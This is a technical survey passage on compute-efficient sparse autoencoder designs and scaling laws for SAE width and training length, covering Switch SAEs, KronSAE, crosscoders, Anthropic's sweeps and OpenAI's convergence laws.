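$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}},$$

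where $E_{i^*}$ is the expert's output. Picking the most probable expert is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so the factor $p_{i^*}(x)$ is there to let the router learn. Left alone, the router might send almost everything to a few favourite experts. A second loss term discourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = M \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i P_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of a batch that goes to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to it. The term is smallest when all experts get equal shares.

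Each activation passes through only $n/M$ latents, so the dense compute per training token falls from $12dn$ to about $12dn/M + 6dM$ FLOPs, where the second term is for the router. Mudide and colleagues treat the router as negligible and claim up to 128 times fewer FLOPs with 128 experts. Their formula gives a factor of 96 at the width they used, 24,576 latents, because the router then makes up a quarter of the parameters in use. The formula also implies that compute is lowest with $M = \sqrt{2n}$ experts, in which case it grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. This would greatly reduce the compute needed for very wide dictionaries if the quality held up with so many experts.

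Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 activations from GPT-2 small ($d = 768$) for 100,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 820 million tokens. At $k = 32$, with 8 or 64 experts, Switch SAEs could often reach the same error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute.

Across a range of sparsities, Switch SAEs had lower error than the TopK baseline when each expert was as wide as the whole baseline, 24,576 latents. An SAE with eight experts then had eight times as many latents for roughly the same FLOPs per token, and the error fell as the number of experts rose. When 24,576 latents were split among 16 to 128 experts, the Switch SAEs took much less compute but were consistently worse than the TopK SAE, though mostly better than the older ReLU design.

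Duplicated features are a likely reason for the loss at equal width. Only one expert runs per activation, and features from different groups can occur together however the features are divided, so several experts have to learn their own copy of a common feature. Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of decoder directions in Switch SAEs had a near-copy elsewhere in the same SAE (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with essentially none in TopK SAEs.

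The drop in explained variance depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs. With eight experts at equal width and $k = 64$, explained variance at GPT-2's layer 8 fell only from 98.9% to 98.7% for the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer, but from 78.2% to 73.3% for the output of that layer's MLP block.

The tenfold figure also counts only the SAE's own FLOPs. Running GPT-2 small up to layer 8 takes about 113 million FLOPs per token, and a dense SAE with 24,576 latents takes about 226 million. Cutting the SAE's share to a tenth would reduce the total from 340 million to 136 million, a factor of 2.5. For the SAE with 32,768 latents on Llama, even eliminating the SAE's compute entirely would reduce the total by only 19%. Switch SAEs are therefore most useful when the dictionary is very wide or when many runs share the same activations.

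Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, got much worse results from Switch SAEs. Like Mudide and colleagues, they trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 for 100,000 steps and tested a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents in 32 experts. It did no better than a TopK SAE with only 768 latents, which used about the same FLOPs. Mudide and colleagues had found that a Switch SAE of this kind came fairly close to a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents. Xu and colleagues attribute their result to redundant experts, but the earlier experiments had redundancy too, so differences in implementation or tuning probably explain at least part of the disagreement.

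Their remedy is to run two or more experts on each activation and let all the latents in those experts compete for the same $k$ places. The design also amplifies the differences between the encoder directions within each expert. At 32 to 128 active latents, it had 37% to 43% lower error than the next-best design at matched FLOPs. Most of the benefit came from going from one expert to two. With two experts, a pair of features that occur together no longer has to be in the same expert, so there is less need for copies.

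*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses the latents of an ordinary top-level SAE for routing. Each of these latents has a small SAE beneath it, which runs only when that latent is active. The lower-level latents therefore account for very little of the compute. This arrangement is natural if specific features usually occur within general ones, as "New York" does within American cities.

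### Factorised encoders

Another way to shrink the encoder pass is to compute fewer scores and combine them. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with a design called KronSAE. Its encoder consists of $h$ groups, each with $p$ scores of one kind, $u_1, \dots, u_p$, and $q$ of another, $v_1, \dots, v_q$. Every pair within a group forms a latent:

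$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{u_i v_j} \ \text{ if both are positive, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

TopK then selects among all the latents as usual. The SAE has $n = hpq$ latents, but the encoder multiplies the activation by only $h(p+q)$ directions. With $h = 1{,}024$ groups and $p = q = 4$, 8,192 directions produce 16,384 latents, and the encoder pass takes half as much compute. Larger groups save more compute but constrain each latent more, since it shares its two directions with more latents.

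On two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, KronSAE reduced the encoder's FLOPs by more than 40%, while explained variance fell by less than 1%. A KronSAE latent can be active only when both of its parts are. Kurochkin and colleagues also found that KronSAEs showed less absorption than TopK SAEs and had latents that were easier to explain. They present the reduction in compute as a side benefit.

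Every SAE in the KronSAE experiments was trained on the same number of tokens, 250 million in the main comparison, so the results show how much compute KronSAE saves at a given width and run length. They don't show how much lower the error would be if the saved compute were used for more latents or more tokens. The saving is also small when the compute for generating activations is included. Running Gemma-2-2B up to its middle layer takes about 2 billion FLOPs per token, and the encoder pass of an SAE with 65,536 latents takes 0.3 billion. With sparse kernels already in use, cutting the encoder pass's compute by 40% saves about 5% of the total.

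### Costlier encoders

If activations take a lot of compute to produce, it may be better to use more compute on each one. The encoder is an obvious place to add it, because it has to estimate in a single pass which latents describe an activation. Sparse coding instead solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation. An SAE encoder amortises that work by learning one function and applying it to every activation, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

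O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an ordinary encoder must have such a gap. They assume $n$ true features in $d < n$ dimensions, with at least two features allowed to be present at once. If few enough are present, a known result called compressed sensing guarantees that some method can recover them exactly from the activation. The proof shows that a single matrix followed by a ReLU cannot:

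1. Take $n$ activations, each containing exactly one feature. A perfect encoder would give each feature's own latent the correct positive score and every other latent a score of zero or less.
2. Now add two of these activations, for features 1 and 2. Before the ReLU, the encoder is linear, so the score of latent 1 is its correct value plus whatever it scored on feature 2 alone.
3. Latent 1 should still have its correct value, so its score on feature 2 alone must have been exactly zero. A negative score would have kept it inactive in step 1, but would make it too low here.
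4. The same holds for every pair. The table of scores for the $n$ activations therefore has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which gives it rank $n$.
5. But the scores are computed from activations with only $d$ dimensions, so the rank can be at most $d$. Since $d < n$, this is a contradiction.

An encoder can use negative scores to suppress interference, but those scores also distort latents that should be active. TopK has the same problem. It selects the right latents as long as their scores are larger than the unwanted ones, but the values of those latents are correct for every pair of features at every strength only if the off-diagonal entries are zero.

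The theorem is about the worst case. It rules out exact recovery of every possible sparse combination, and O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with earlier proofs that simple encoders recover most combinations with high probability. A developer therefore can't use it to estimate how large the gap is on real activations.

Their first measurements used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three present at a time. Each method's score was the correlation between the recovered and true feature values. When the encoders were trained to predict the true values, an MLP encoder, which has a hidden layer between the activation and the latents, scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. When each method had to learn both the features and their values, the MLP's advantage almost vanished, and sparse coding scored more than 10% better than either. The gap between the MLP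 and the SAE was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

They also trained three encoders, each with 16,896 latents, on 406 million tokens of activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o write an explanation for each of 500 latents, then tested whether a second copy of GPT-4o could use the explanation to predict where the latent was active.

| Encoder | Normalized MSE | Active latents | Dead latents | Median explanation score (F1) |
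|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP had 10% less error with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to explain. This is evidence against the worry that a stronger encoder would find features that the subject model doesn't use, although an explanation can be accurate even if the subject model doesn't use the feature. O'Neill and colleagues say that their sparse coding was poorly optimised, and its sparsity was so different that its error is hard to compare. They did not test TopK encoders.

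Both autoencoders were trained on the same number of tokens, but the one with the MLP encoder used roughly six times as much compute per token. The MLP's hidden layer had 8,448 units, which brought the whole autoencoder to about 162 million weights, compared with 26 million for the ordinary SAE. An ordinary SAE six times as wide might have gained as much or more. The paper's title refers to compute-optimal inference, but this experiment doesn't show whether an MLP encoder is the best use of a fixed training budget.

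Part of the gap takes little compute to close, because an encoder can choose the right latents and still give them the wrong values. Gao and colleagues froze the set of active latents in their trained SAEs and recomputed only the values, which noticeably lowered the error, even with TopK. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects each latent to only a few entries of the activation. With seven entries per latent, a similar correction lowered the relative error by 0.024 and made encoding 2.6 times slower.

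Other designs improve the choice of latents by repeating the encoding step. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses five steps, each of which corrects the previous selection, and found little difference between three and ten. The iterative method in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK, a variant of TopK. *Beyond SAEs* uses about 69% of each training step for sparse coding, which makes its dictionaries agree much better between runs that start from different random weights, a benefit that reconstruction error alone does not measure.

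Generating activations takes the same compute whichever of these encoders is used, so a more demanding encoder raises total compute by a smaller factor than it raises training compute alone. Suppose a method needs 13 times the training FLOPs of a dense SAE with 32,768 latents on Llama's layer 16. Including generation, the total rises from 8.6 billion to about 28 billion FLOPs per token, just over three times as much. At equal compute, the method would then have to beat an ordinary SAE trained on about three times as many tokens. At 16 million latents, generation is a small share of the total, and the ordinary SAE would get nearly 13 times as many tokens.

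## Sweeps over width and training length at Anthropic and after

Anthropic made the first published attempt to find the best split of compute between width and training tokens for an SAE. Jack Lindsey and four colleagues described it in an April 2024 note in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early results that Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A month later, Anthropic used the same kind of analysis to plan an SAE with 34 million latents.

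### The first sweep

In the April note, Lindsey and his colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 norm of the latents. They tried many combinations of width and number of training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on one batch of activations. They kept the learning rate, batch size and optimiser the same. For each amount of compute, they looked for the combination with the lowest loss.

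A grid of runs like this contains IsoFLOP profiles. If widths and step counts both increase by doubling, runs with equal compute lie along a diagonal of the grid, and the lowest loss on each diagonal is the minimum of one profile.

Developers can't use the sweep to choose the L1 coefficient, because losses computed with different coefficients aren't comparable. Anthropic instead chose the coefficient by how useful the resulting latents were. The trends looked qualitatively similar with other coefficients and when L0 replaced the L1 norm.

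The position of the minimum can still depend on how the loss measures sparsity. A second note in the same collection, on how Anthropic trains its SAEs, mentions cases in which halving the number of latents and doubling the length of training changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. The two runs in each pair use the same compute and have nearly the same training loss, but a loss that counted active latents would favour the narrower SAE trained for longer. TopK fixes L0, so any benefit of the longer run would have to appear as lower error.

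Anthropic expected many of the qualitative trends to apply broadly but warned that the details would probably vary with the subject model, the layer and the training set-up. In its own small-model runs, error varied with where the SAE was placed. With 131,072 latents, 200,000 steps and an L1 coefficient of 5, normalized MSE was 0.066 for the MLP of a one-layer model, 0.125 for an MLP in a four-layer model and 0.163 for that model's residual stream. Because these runs all used the same width and number of steps, they don't show whether the best split of compute between the two also varies. OpenAI's later law relating error to width and sparsity also comes from a single layer, as *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out before testing whether such laws change from layer to layer.

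The note also warned that the link between low loss and useful latents is imperfect and might not hold at larger scales. It recommended that other groups run their own sweeps and keep inspecting the latents by eye.

### Planning the 34-million-latent SAE

Templeton and colleagues ran a sweep of the same design in their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They used each activation only once, so the number of steps was proportional to the amount of fresh data. With the best split between latents and steps at each compute budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and steps also grew approximately as power laws. The number of latents grew "somewhat more quickly", though they cautioned that this might change at larger budgets.

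Anthropic researchers then trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. For the largest, they used the scaling analysis to choose the number of steps that would minimise training loss at a fixed compute budget.

The finding about growth rates limits the possible exponents. If width grows as $C^{p}$ and compute is proportional to width times tokens, then tokens must grow as $C^{1-p}$. Width growing faster means that $p$ is above 0.5, and the number of tokens per latent falls as the budget rises:

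$$\frac{T_{\text{opt}}}{n_{\text{opt}}} \propto C^{\,1-2p} .$$

A budget 100 times larger would reduce the best number of tokens per latent by 37% if $p = 0.55$, and by 60% if $p = 0.6$. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, which keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant. Anthropic's result is closer to that of Kaplan and colleagues in that size grows faster than training data, but "somewhat more quickly" suggests a much smaller imbalance than theirs, which had model size growing as $C^{0.73}$.

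If the loss follows the parametric law used for language models, $p = b/(a+b)$, and a value above 0.5 means the data exponent $b$ is larger than the width exponent $a$.

There are reasons to be careful even about the direction. The sweep used a single learning rate, although the best learning rate fell as budgets grew, and Porian and colleagues showed for language models that uneven tuning can change the exponent a great deal. Templeton and colleagues also don't describe a second large run with the same compute and a different width, so there is no equivalent of DeepMind's comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher to show that the split chosen for the 34-million-latent SAE was better than another. Around 65% of that SAE's latents were dead at the end of training, leaving about 12 million in use.

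### What others can reuse

Because Claude 3 Sonnet is a commercial model, Templeton and colleagues did not report its size and left the units off some plots, citing safety and competitive reasons. Their description of the sweep also gives no exponents, though Anthropic could have published these without disclosing how much compute it used, because exponents don't depend on the units.

Without an exponent, a developer can't extrapolate a small experiment very far. Suppose a pilot sweep finds the best width at one budget, and the real run will have 1,000 times as much compute. The best SAE would be 32 times as wide as the pilot if $p$ is 0.5, 45 times if it is 0.55 and 63 times if it is 0.6. The number of training tokens would be 32, 22 and 16 times as large, respectively. The values 0.55 and 0.6 fit the published description about equally well, and 0.5 is its lower limit.

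The default number of steps can't replace a scaling-law estimate of training length, because the number of training tokens also depends on batch size. In the April recipe, Anthropic suggests 200,000 steps with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activations, which is about 410 or 820 million tokens. A January 2025 recipe in its Transformer Circuits Thread uses batches of 32,768, and 200,000 steps of that size would be 6.6 billion tokens. In both recipes, Anthropic advises varying the number of steps according to scaling laws, so it evidently kept using the method for its own planning.

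Other groups can reuse the procedure, along with the rough expectation that width should grow at least as fast as data. Anthropic counted only the SAE's own compute, so a group whose compute budget must also cover running the subject model should use a wider SAE than such a sweep would find optimal, for the reason given in the previous section.

### A sweep on text embeddings

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, published numerical fits, but for SAEs trained on text embeddings. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and search engines compare these vectors to find texts with similar meanings. They used an OpenAI model to embed 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, then trained TopK SAEs on each collection separately. Each vector had 1,536 numbers, the SAEs had between 3,072 and 12,288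 latents, and $k$ ranged from 16 to 128.

At each $k$, they fitted separate power laws for normalized MSE as a function of width and of training compute. The table gives the rates of decline as positive exponents.

| $k$ | Width exponent, astrophysics | Width exponent, computer science | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
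| 128 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

An exponent of 0.12 means doubling the width cuts the error by 8%, and 0.18 means a 12% cut. In computer science, extra width helped more when more latents were active. In astrophysics, the exponent rose up to $k = 64$ and then fell.

They describe the compute fits as showing how the compute-optimal size scales, but they give no formula for the best width or training length, and one can't reliably be derived from the two sets of exponents. Under the parametric law with no irreducible loss, the best attainable error falls as $C^{-c}$ with $c = ab/(a+b)$, so the exponent for optimal width, $b/(a+b)$, equals $c/a$. Dividing the numbers in the table gives values from 0.72 to 1.07, which would put nearly all of a growing budget into width. A value above one would require training tokens to fall as the budget grows, which the law does not allow.

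The design of the experiment explains these odd values better than any real advantage to greater width. Every SAE trained for about 13,200 steps, so doubling the width also doubled the total compute. When training length is constant, final error has the same exponent against compute as against width, and the two sets of exponents are indeed close. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues also counted compute at intermediate steps, but runs of the same length give little evidence of how low a narrower SAE's error could go with longer training.

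The constants in the compute fits also need care. At $k = 32$, the formula for the error is $5.25\,C^{-0.13}$. At the usual count of $12dn$ FLOPs per embedding, the widest SAE used about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, for which the formula predicts an error of 0.05. The measured errors were 0.152 and 0.146 on the two collections. Rounding the exponent can't explain a gap this large. Leaving the batch size out of the compute raises the prediction to about 0.125, and they may have counted compute this way.

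The embedding sweep also repeated its training data, whereas Anthropic's runs made a single pass. With batches of 1,024, each SAE processed about 13.5 million embeddings, or roughly 50 passes through the astrophysics collection and 88 through the computer science one. The sweep therefore neither supports nor contradicts Anthropic's finding that width should grow somewhat faster than training length.

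The tenfold reduction in compute that Mudide and colleagues found for Switch SAEs also comes from runs of equal length, in which extra compute went only into width. The reduction might have been smaller if some of the compute for the ordinary TopK SAEs had gone into longer runs, though Switch SAEs might also have gained from a different length. Mudide and colleagues also found that the disadvantage of Switch SAEs at equal width shrank as the SAEs grew.

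### Small exponents and flat profiles

The width exponents help estimate how much a poor split of compute between width and training length raises the loss. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the exponents are about 0.35. If an SAE's exponents for width and data were both 0.15, within the range that O'Neill, Wu and colleagues found for width, its IsoFLOP profile would be much flatter.

With equal exponents, the width and data terms are the same size at the optimum. Doubling the width and halving the data multiplies one by $2^{-a}$ and the other by $2^{a}$, so the reducible loss, the part above the irreducible loss, changes by a factor of

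$$\frac{2^{-a} + 2^{a}}{2} .$$

This is 1.030 for $a = 0.35$ and 1.005 for $a = 0.15$, so a language model at twice its best size would do 3% worse on this measure, and an SAE at twice its best width would do 0.5% worse. Making up the difference would take about 18% more compute for the language model and 7% more for the SAE.

Such a profile would produce pairs of runs like Anthropic's, with less than a 1% difference in error, but other exponents could too. Random variation between runs would easily hide a half-percent effect, so an IsoFLOP sweep of SAEs may need several runs at each setting to locate its minimum.

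A flat loss profile means that a poor split between width and training length does little harm, but only if reconstruction loss is what matters. An SAE with twice as many latents is a different dictionary, and in Anthropic's example the two SAEs also differed by 30% in the number of latents active on a token. When two such SAEs have nearly the same loss, examining their latents is a more sensible way to choose between them than measuring the loss more precisely.

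### Crosscoders compared at equal compute

Anthropic later used sweeps over width and training length to compare two designs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, an SAE whose latents each read from and write to several layers of the subject model. A feature often persists in the residual stream through many layers. A crosscoder can represent it with one latent, whereas separate SAEs have to learn it again at each layer.

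Anthropic's "Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" compared crosscoders trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model with sets of 18 ordinary SAEs, one per layer. For both designs, it varied the number of latents and the number of training steps, and picked the best number of latents at each compute budget. This is fairer than comparing them at a fixed training length, which might suit one design better than the other. The paper does not give exponents for how the best split between latents and steps changes with compute.

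A crosscoder latent needs an encoder direction and a decoder direction at every layer, so in this model it takes as much compute to train as 18 SAE latents. The compute that trains a crosscoder with 100,000 latents could instead train 18 SAEs with 100,000 latents each. Crosscoders had much lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but higher loss than separate SAEs trained with the same compute. At large budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

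The ranking of crosscoders and separate SAEs depends on the measure. The training loss penalizes a crosscoder latent separately for each layer it writes to. If one instead counts the latents needed to describe the whole model on one token, a latent that covers ten layers counts once, while separate SAEs might need ten latents. On this measure, Lindsey and colleagues found a very large advantage for crosscoders at the same budgets, even though they had still chosen the widths by training loss.

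They also tried to reduce the compute by restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no window size gave an especially good tradeoff between loss and compute. A restricted crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one with the same compute.

In another variant, the weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Its compute efficiency was between those of the other two designs, slightly below that of the separate SAEs. But this result assumes dense matrix operations. Each latent has one encoder direction and, if latents are spread evenly over 18 layers, an average of 9.5 decoder directions. Most of the compute therefore goes into the decoder, where sparse kernels save the most.

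Ignoring the small offsets, an ordinary SAE latent takes two encoder and three decoder operations per token, and sparse kernels reduce these five units of work to about one. A weakly causal latent takes $2 + 3 \times 9.5 = 30.5$ units, which sparse kernels also reduce to about one. The weakly causal variant would therefore gain about six times as much as ordinary SAEs from sparse kernels. This supports the suggestion by Lindsey and colleagues that sparse kernels could put the variant ahead of ordinary SAEs.

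The saving in practice is likely to be smaller. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. These resemble weakly causal crosscoders, but they predict the outputs of the model's MLP blocks from the blocks' inputs. Sparse decoding made each training step 2.9 times as fast. The same count of operations for 36 layers would give an estimate of more than 50 times, but a step also takes time for communication between processors and other work that a FLOP count leaves out. Zhuo and colleagues report scaling laws for width and sparsity, but those laws don't specify how to divide a compute budget between width and training length.

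## Training to convergence instead of to a compute budget

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs towards two targets. The first, which they call L(C), is the lowest error that a given amount of compute allows. Anthropic used this target in its sweeps, but Gao and colleagues doubted that it makes sense for SAEs. The second, L(N), is the error that an SAE of a given width reaches when it trains until it stops improving, however much compute that takes. It leaves open how wide the SAE should be.

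Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders mainly on activations from GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, and from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Every text was 64 tokens long, and they rescaled each activation vector to length 1.

### The lowest error for a given amount of compute

For SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

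where $L$ is the normalized MSE and $C$ is the training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The smallest SAEs did not follow the trend. The formula gives these values:

| Compute (fraction of GPT-4's pretraining) | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.319 | 0.409 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.263 | 0.353 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.217 | 0.307 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.179 | 0.269 |
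| $10^{-5}$ | 0.147 | 0.237 |

Training an SAE with ten times the compute removes about 18% of its reducible error, and halving that error takes about 3,800 times the compute. Language models improve much faster with compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, and 49 times the compute halves it. Because SAE error falls so slowly, halving the compute budget raises the reducible error by only 6%.

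### Is it fair to compare errors across widths?

Finding L(C) requires comparing the errors of SAEs with different widths. Gao and colleagues object to this comparison because a wider SAE has an easier task at the same $k$.

The task becomes easier as an SAE gets wider because there are more possible sets of active latents. With $k = 32$, an SAE with $2^{20}$ latents (about a million) can choose among roughly $2^{522}$ sets, and one with $2^{24}$ latents (about 16 million) among roughly $2^{650}$. Each doubling of the width adds 32 bits to the description of an activation, not counting the latents' values. Some of the improvement from extra width may come from this longer description alone.

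To understand the irreducible loss, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, which contains no features to find. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small's activations, which also have 768 dimensions. Making an SAE 16 times wider would therefore reduce the error by about 10% on noise and 51% on real activations. This suggests that most of the benefit of width depends on structure in the activations. However, an SAE can exploit that structure in unhelpful ways, such as splitting one common feature among many narrow latents.

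The effect is still large enough to move the minimum of an IsoFLOP profile. If the exponents for width and data are both 0.15, the illustrative value used in the previous section, doubling the best width at fixed compute raises the reducible error by only 0.5%. On noise, doubling the width lowers the error by 2.7%. Suppose we cancel that advantage by multiplying each SAE's error by $n^{0.04}$. If $x$ is the width divided by the original best width, and the irreducible error is zero, the quantity to minimise is proportional to

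$$x^{0.04}\,\big(x^{-0.15} + x^{0.15}\big) .$$

Its minimum is at $x \approx 0.16$, so the best SAE becomes one-sixth as wide and trains on six times as many tokens. Even a correction of $n^{0.01}$ would make it 36% narrower. Nobody knows the right correction for GPT-4, but it is probably smaller than for GPT-2 small, because the same extra bits have to describe more dimensions. The objection is therefore serious for choosing the split between width and tokens, but it does little to weaken the finding that larger SAEs reconstruct better.

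L(C) remains a reasonable target for anyone who needs accurate reconstructions. When Gao and colleagues ran the subject model on reconstructed activations, with sparsity fixed and only the width varying, the damage to its predictions followed a clean power law in the MSE. A wide SAE's lower error therefore means that its reconstruction preserves more of what the subject model uses. L(N) avoids the unfair comparison only because it doesn't involve choosing a width. For each width, it compares an SAE with earlier versions of itself.

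Gao and colleagues conclude that the ideal number of training tokens would lie somewhere between the two targets. This makes sense if L(C) gives too much weight to width. Its runs would then be too wide and too short, while training to convergence uses compute on tokens that barely help. They don't give a formula for that number.

### How many tokens convergence takes

Gao and colleagues count an SAE as converged when its error is within a small tolerance of its final value. The error at convergence measures the best reconstruction their training method can achieve at that width.

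In a sweep from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, convergence took 0.6 to 7.9 billion tokens. Changing only the learning rate at a single width could move the number from 2.0 to 7.9 billion. The number of tokens to convergence grew with the number of latents $n$ as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues caution that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a few widely spaced learning rates.

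With these exponents, an SAE 16 times as wide needs 5.3 to 6.1 times as many tokens and 84 to 97 times as much compute to converge.

$T$ can't keep growing more slowly than $n$ forever, because the average latent is active on $kT/n$ tokens, and that number would shrink towards zero. Gao and colleagues allow for one small exception. Their initialization would make an infinitely wide TopK SAE optimal before any training, so $T$ could keep growing as a power of $n$ with an exponent very slightly below one. They expect this to make little difference at realistic widths.

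The average latent is still far from that limit. If an SAE with 65,536 latents and $k = 32$ converges in 4 billion tokens, which is within the range of the sweep, its average latent is active on about 2 million of them. Extrapolating to $2^{24}$ latents gives 111 to 147 billion tokens, and the average latent would still be active on 210,000 to 280,000 of them. Rare latents will run short of data much sooner, so they are likely to deviate from the trend first.

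### Why the implied split isn't an IsoFLOP optimum

If $T$ grows as $n^{q}$ and compute is proportional to $nT$, then compute grows as $n^{1+q}$. Turning this around gives

$$n \propto C^{\frac{1}{1+q}}, \qquad T \propto C^{\frac{q}{1+q}} .$$

For GPT-2 small, with $q = 0.6$, width grows as $C^{0.63}$ and tokens as $C^{0.38}$. For GPT-4, with $q = 0.65$, the exponents are 0.61 and 0.39. In both cases, with ten times the compute, one can train a converged SAE about four times as wide on about two and a half times as many tokens.

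These exponents do not come from comparing runs with equal compute, as an IsoFLOP analysis would, though they look like the result of one. They also agree with Anthropic's finding that the best width grows somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Near convergence, adding tokens hardly reduces the error but adding width still reduces it, so moving some compute from tokens to width would lower the error.

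*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* shows this directly, using SAEs with $k = 32$ trained on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B at four widths and three training lengths. Some pairs of runs used the same SAE compute, with one SAE twice as wide and the other trained for twice as long. The table gives the best explained variance at each setting.

| Trained on 1.28 billion tokens | Explained variance | Trained on 640 million tokens | Explained variance |
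|---|---|---|---|
| 16k latents | 0.653 | 32k latents | 0.680 |
| 32k latents | 0.681 | 64k latents | 0.700 |
| 64k latents | 0.703 | 128k latents | 0.711 |

The wider SAE did better in every pair. The SAE with 16k latents had almost converged by 640 million tokens, when it explained 0.652 of the variance. Doubling its training length added 0.001, while doubling its width added 0.028. The wider SAE's advantage shrinks lower in the table, where the SAEs are further from convergence. The 128k SAE still gained 0.009 when its training length doubled.

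A very short run can also be a mistake. With 128 million tokens, the 128k SAE explained 0.673 of the variance, less than the 0.680 explained by the 32k SAE with 640 million. The shorter run used 20% less compute, but the trend across widths suggests that using the difference for more latents would have added only about 0.003. At this budget, the best training length is between near-convergence and a run this short. All these comparisons rank SAEs by reconstruction, so the objection about width still applies.

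Runs trained to convergence may have the wrong amount of training but the right growth rates, depending on how convergence is defined. Suppose the loss follows the parametric law $L = E + An^{-a} + BT^{-b}$. If an SAE counts as converged when the data term falls below a fixed amount, the number of tokens needed is the same at every width, which contradicts what Gao and colleagues measured. If the data term must instead fall to a fixed fraction of the width term, $T$ grows as $n^{a/b}$. The compute-optimal $T$ grows at the same rate, so the converged runs would be too long by a constant factor but have the right exponents. Gao and colleagues specify only a small tolerance, and the law may not describe SAEs accurately. Their exponents are a guide to how much training a wide SAE needs to converge, but they are not a substitute for an IsoFLOP fit.

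### The joint law for width and sparsity

Converged SAEs are useful for measuring the effect of width because the length of training no longer matters much. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the converged error of their GPT-4 SAEs across widths and sparsities:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k},$$

with

$$\alpha = -0.50,\quad \beta_k = 0.26,\quad \beta_n = -0.017,\quad \gamma = -0.042,\quad \zeta = -1.32,\quad \eta = -0.085 .$$

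The first term, the reducible error, is a power law in the width $n$ at fixed $k$. Its exponent is $0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. The second term, the irreducible error, depends only on $k$. The formula holds only when $k$ is much smaller than the activation dimension $d$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$.

For $k = 32$, $\ln k$ is 3.466, which gives a width exponent of 0.163 and an irreducible error of $e^{-1.615} = 0.199$. With $n = 2^{20}$, the exponent in the first term is

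$$-0.50 + 0.901 - 0.236 - 2.018 = -1.852,$$

so the reducible error is 0.157 and the total is 0.356. With $n = 2^{24}$, the reducible error falls to 0.100 and the total to 0.299. Making the SAE 16 times wider removes 36% of the reducible error but only 16% of the total, and two-thirds of what remains is irreducible.

| $k$ | Width exponent | Irreducible error | Total at $2^{20}$ latents | Total at $2^{24}$ latents |
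|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.356 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.277 | 0.231 |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.221 | 0.187 |

The published plot of the law stops short of a million latents, so all these totals are extrapolations.

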